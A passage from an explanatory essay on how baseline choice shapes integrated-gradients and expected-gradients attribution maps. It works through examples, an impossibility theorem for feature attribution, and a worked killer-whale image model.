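Higgs and colleagues also changed the IG baseline. With the system's mean state as the baseline, the importance scores were roughly symmetric between the two lobes. With an extreme state at the far left, the scores were close to zero near that state and grew towards the right lobe. They write that "neither picture is wrong", and that an explicit baseline is an advantage because it makes clear which question is being asked. They add that a variable may look important only because its value is far from the baseline. Results from a system with three variables can't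 show how well any of this works for photographs, but they show that disagreement between baselines isn't necessarily an error.

### Equal outputs can still give different maps

Baselines with equal outputs can give different maps, as the neutral baselines in the two-pixel model show. The question being asked therefore can't be only "why this output and not that one", because that question is the same for all of these baselines.

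Integrated gradients compares two images as well as their outputs, so the full question is "why does the model give this output for this image and that output for that one?" A black baseline and a white one both score 0, but they are different images, so their attribution maps can differ without contradicting each other.

Even with both images fixed, there is more than one way to divide the difference. Sundararajan and Najmi use the example $f(x_1, x_2) = \min(x_1, x_2)$, with the input $(5, 1)$ and the baseline $(0, 0)$. The output rises from 0 to 1. IG moves along the straight line between them, where $x_2$ is always the smaller value, and gives it all the credit. Baseline Shapley switches one feature at a time and averages over the two orders. The second switch always produces the whole rise, so each feature gets ½. (Sundararajan and Najmi print 2.5 and −1.5, but their own definition gives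 ½ and ½.)

The baseline therefore defines only part of the question. It is what the input is compared with, while the method determines how to divide credit among features that act together. The choice between marginal and conditional filling also changes the question.

An IG attribution doesn't show what would happen if only one feature changed, because IG moves all the features together. In the same example, the first feature gets an attribution of zero, yet setting it alone to its baseline value would lower the output from 1 to 0.

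### Comparisons that aren't worth making

A user can ask why a photograph of a killer whale scores higher than random noise, but noise is off-distribution, so the network's response to it may reveal little about how the network treats photographs. Higgs and colleagues similarly warn that a mean state can be a poor baseline because the system may never reach it. Even the straight line between two realistic states can pass through states with no physical meaning.

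Merrick and Taly show how a comparison can go wrong, using a model that estimated the chance that an adult earns over $50,000 a year. They wanted to explain its low score for a highly educated person, and first drew references uniformly from the possible values of each feature. Nearly all the attribution, −0.79, fell on capital gains, although this person had none and neither did over 90% of the people in the data. The attribution was correct for the comparison they made, but almost every artificial reference had capital gains, so the references resembled very few real people.

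The contrastive argument covers only what a map refers to, not whether the comparison is useful, so the user still has to choose a realistic and relevant baseline.

With EG, the comparison is less clear. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) interprets Shapley values as answers to "why $f(x)$ rather than $\mathbb{E}[f(x)]$?", which also fits EG's total. But the paper points out that there may be no input with that average output. If half the references score 0 and half score 1, the average is 0.5, but no reference scores 0.5. It makes more sense to read an EG map as a summary of many comparisons with real images.

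An average can hide large attributions of opposite sign. In Merrick and Taly's model of hourly bicycle rentals, the hour of the day had the largest attribution in over 60% of the individual comparisons, but its positive and negative values mostly cancelled, leaving an average of only 3 for a prediction of 210 rentals.

They suggest grouping references that lead to similar attributions. In the income example, education had an average attribution of −0.01 over the whole dataset, but the averages for five groups ranged from −0.47 to 0.08. References for photographs could be grouped the same way by computing a separate IG map for each one, but this would take much more computation than ordinary EG.

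### Choosing the map first and the question later

If every baseline is legitimate for some question, an analyst can try several, keep the map that looks best, and then claim that they had meant to ask the question that fits its baseline.

A loan example from Sundararajan and Najmi shows how a baseline that helps one person can mislead another. A rejected applicant can finish high school but can't change their age. If the baseline uses the applicant's own age, age gets zero attribution, and the explanation covers only things the applicant can change. The same explanation wouldn't help a regulator check for age discrimination, because age would get zero attribution even if the model relied on it heavily.

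Mamalakis et al. and Higgs et al. ask researchers to report the baseline with every map. The regulator could then see that the baseline hid any effect of age, but not how many other baselines the analyst had tried. A better safeguard is to write down the question and the baseline before computing any maps, and to let the person who needs the explanation choose the comparison, as Merrick and Taly do.

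Sundararajan and Najmi acknowledge that choosing a baseline and interpreting its effect takes mental effort, and that sometimes no baseline is clearly better than the others. In that case, they suggest averaging over random baselines. An analyst can also manipulate the reference distribution those baselines are drawn from, so the same safeguards apply.

### "Which pixels did the model use?"

Many users have no comparison in mind and only want to know which pixels the model used. A defender of the contrastive argument can reply that this question is incomplete, because a model uses a pixel if changing the pixel would change the output, and that can depend on the pixel's new value. A network's output might change when a grey pixel turns white but not when it turns black.

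This reply doesn't succeed as a defense of IG, because someone can specify the change and still not find the answer in the map. In the two-pixel model, the dark object pixel gets zero attribution with a black baseline. Knowing the baseline explains the zero but doesn't show whether the model used the pixel.

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, prove that the problem goes well beyond pixels that match the baseline. They consider a user who wants to know how the output changes when one feature moves by up to $\delta$ from its present value. The user has two possibilities in mind, such as rising and falling, and tries to tell them apart from the attributions. The theorem says that no rule for doing so can be guaranteed to beat random guessing, under three conditions:

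- The attribution method is complete and linear. Here "linear" means that if the model is a sum of separate functions, one per feature, each feature gets the attribution its own function would get alone. IG and EG meet both requirements.
- At least some of the baseline values for the feature lie more than $\delta$ from its value in the input.
- The possible models include ones that behave in either way near the input and continue in straight-line pieces elsewhere. Large enough ReLU networks can do this.

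A good rule would have high specificity, the rate at which it correctly keeps the first possibility, and high sensitivity, the rate at which it correctly switches to the second. Taking the worst case over all the possible models, the theorem states that

$$\text{specificity} \le 1 - \text{sensitivity}$$

A coin toss that ignores the map achieves equality, with 0.5 for each.

Four models that each take a single pixel as input show why. The input is mid-grey (0.5), the baseline is black (0), and the user wants to know how each model behaves between 0.4 and 0.6.

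| Model for $x$ below 0.4 | Model for $x$ from 0.4 | Output as the pixel brightens from 0.4 to 0.6 | IG attribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| $x$ | $x$ | Rises | 0.5 |
| $1.5x$ | $1 - x$ | Falls | 0.5 |
| $1.25x$ | $0.5$ | Doesn't change | 0.5 |
| $0.5 - 0.25x$ | $x$ | Rises | 0 |

By completeness, the attribution in every row is $f(0.5) - f(0)$, so it depends on the output at black, which can vary independently of the model's behavior near 0.5. The first three models have the same attribution but behave differently near the input, and the last model has a different attribution from the first even though the two behave identically there.

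### What a different baseline can and can't repair

A white baseline would give the first two models in the table different attributions, −0.5 and 0.5. But if the second model's output turned upwards after 0.6 and reached 1 at white, its attributions would match the first model's for both baselines. Averaging over a reference distribution doesn't avoid the problem either, since the theorem covers any distribution with some values outside the range of interest.

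Moving the baseline inside that range does help. With a baseline of 0.45, the four models have attributions of 0.05, −0.05, 0 and 0.05, which correctly show whether the output rises, falls or stays level. However, this is almost the same as measuring the gradient, and it gives up the comparison with a distant image. Higgs and colleagues saw a similar effect with Shapley values. When they took references from real states near the input, the pattern of importance resembled that of the gradient. (Such averages can also cancel, as they do for EG with Gaussian noise around a photograph.)

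A counterfactual baseline is also identical to the input in most pixels. The theorem's second condition fails at those pixels, but they get zero attribution for any model.

Bilodeau and colleagues prove that for small enough changes to the input, the gradient can perfectly distinguish a pixel that affects the output from one that barely does. IG lacks this guarantee, but the gradient can also fail for larger changes, because it may be different just beyond the point where it was measured.

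The theorem concerns the worst case, and trained networks may not behave like the models in the proof. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) dismisses the result as unsurprising because it relies on highly non-linear models, which is too strong a criticism because the second model in the table has only one bend. The paper more fairly contrasts the theorem with its own impossibility result, which applies to very simple functions of correlated features.

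To show that failures are also common on average, Bilodeau and colleagues study the models $f(x) = ax^n - x$ at $x = 1$, with $a$ drawn from a standard normal distribution. They state that the attribution and the slope have opposite signs for 25% to 50% of these models whenever the mean of $x^n$ over the references is between ½ and 1. This is true only under an extra condition, such as the references averaging to zero. With $n = 2$ and a single baseline of 0.8, the mean of $x^2$ is 0.64, but the signs differ only if $a$ is between 0.5 and about 0.56, which has a probability of about 2%. So the failure rate depends heavily on how far the baseline is from the input.

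They also ran experiments on five tabular and three image datasets, training ten networks on each. They changed one feature at a time by up to 10% of its range and checked whether the attributions predicted the direction or the size of the effect. IG was close to random guessing in almost all the tests. The gradient and every other method they tried were also close to random guessing on the image datasets, so these results don't show that the gradient is a practical alternative for photographs.

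A baseline of zeros generally did worse than one with every feature at its minimum. For the tabular data, this may be because zero was the mean after rescaling, so some features fell below the baseline. The test of direction treats a positive attribution as a sign that increasing the feature raises the output. If a feature is below the baseline, $x_i - x'_i$ is negative and reverses the attribution's sign, even in a linear model. No feature is below its minimum, so the minimum baseline avoids this. Dividing each attribution by $x_i - x'_i$ would have made the test fairer, although the theorem would still apply.

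No choice of a distant baseline can therefore guarantee an answer to whether brightening a pixel slightly would raise the score, whether the score is insensitive to small changes in the pixel, or how far the pixel would have to change to alter the prediction. These questions call for running the model on changed images. For one feature, Bilodeau and colleagues show that $n$ random trials detect a dependence with a probability of at least

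$$1 - \left(1 - \frac{2\varepsilon}{L\delta}\right)^n$$

Here $\varepsilon$ is the smallest effect that matters, $\delta$ is the size of the allowed change and $L$ limits how fast the output can change. With $\varepsilon = 0.01$, $\delta = 0.05$ and $L = 1$, five trials detect the dependence 92% of the time. Searching every combination of changes to ten pixels takes about 20,000 trials, and this grows exponentially with the number of pixels. But a user who wants to test one particular change, such as painting over a hospital's marker on an X-ray, needs only one extra run of the model.

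### One photograph, three questions

Suppose a simple model scores photographs for "killer whale" from the blue values of three regions: the whale's black skin $b$, its white patch $w$ and the sea $s$. The model is

$$f(b, w, s) = 0.4(w - b) + 0.5s$$

In this photograph, $b = 0$, $w = 1$ and $s = 0.8$, so the score is 0.8. Suppose that the average training photograph has a value of 0.4 in each region, and that removing the whale fills its place with sea at 0.8. The table gives the attributions for three questions.

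| Why does the photograph score higher than... | Score compared with | Black skin | White patch | Sea |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a black screen? | 0 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| a typical photograph? | 0.2 | 0.16 | 0.24 | 0.2 |
| the same scene without the whale? | 0.4 | 0.32 | 0.08 | 0 |

The baseline for the first question is a black image. The map shows how the score builds up as the photograph brightens from black, with equal credit for the white patch and the sea. The black skin gets no credit because it is black in every image on the line from the baseline to the photograph, so the map doesn't show that the model ignores it.

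For the second question, EG uses training photographs as references. The map shows what raises this photograph's score above the references' average, and all three regions contribute. It doesn't show what separates a killer whale from a dolphin, because dolphins make up only a small share of the references.

For the third question, the baseline is a counterfactual image with the same sea but no whale. The map divides the increase in score, from 0.4 without the whale to 0.8 with it, among the pixels, and most of the credit now goes to the black skin. The sea gets zero because it is the same in both images, but the baseline's score of 0.4 shows that the sea still matters a great deal. The user should therefore report that score with the map.

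None of the three maps directly shows what would happen if the whale's skin were slightly lighter. The slope is −0.4, so raising $b$ from 0 to 0.1 would lower the score by 0.04, but the skin's attributions are 0, 0.16 and 0.32. In this linear model, the user could recover the slope from the second or third map by dividing the skin's attribution by $b$ minus its baseline value. With a deep network, they would have to lighten the skin in the photograph and run the network again.
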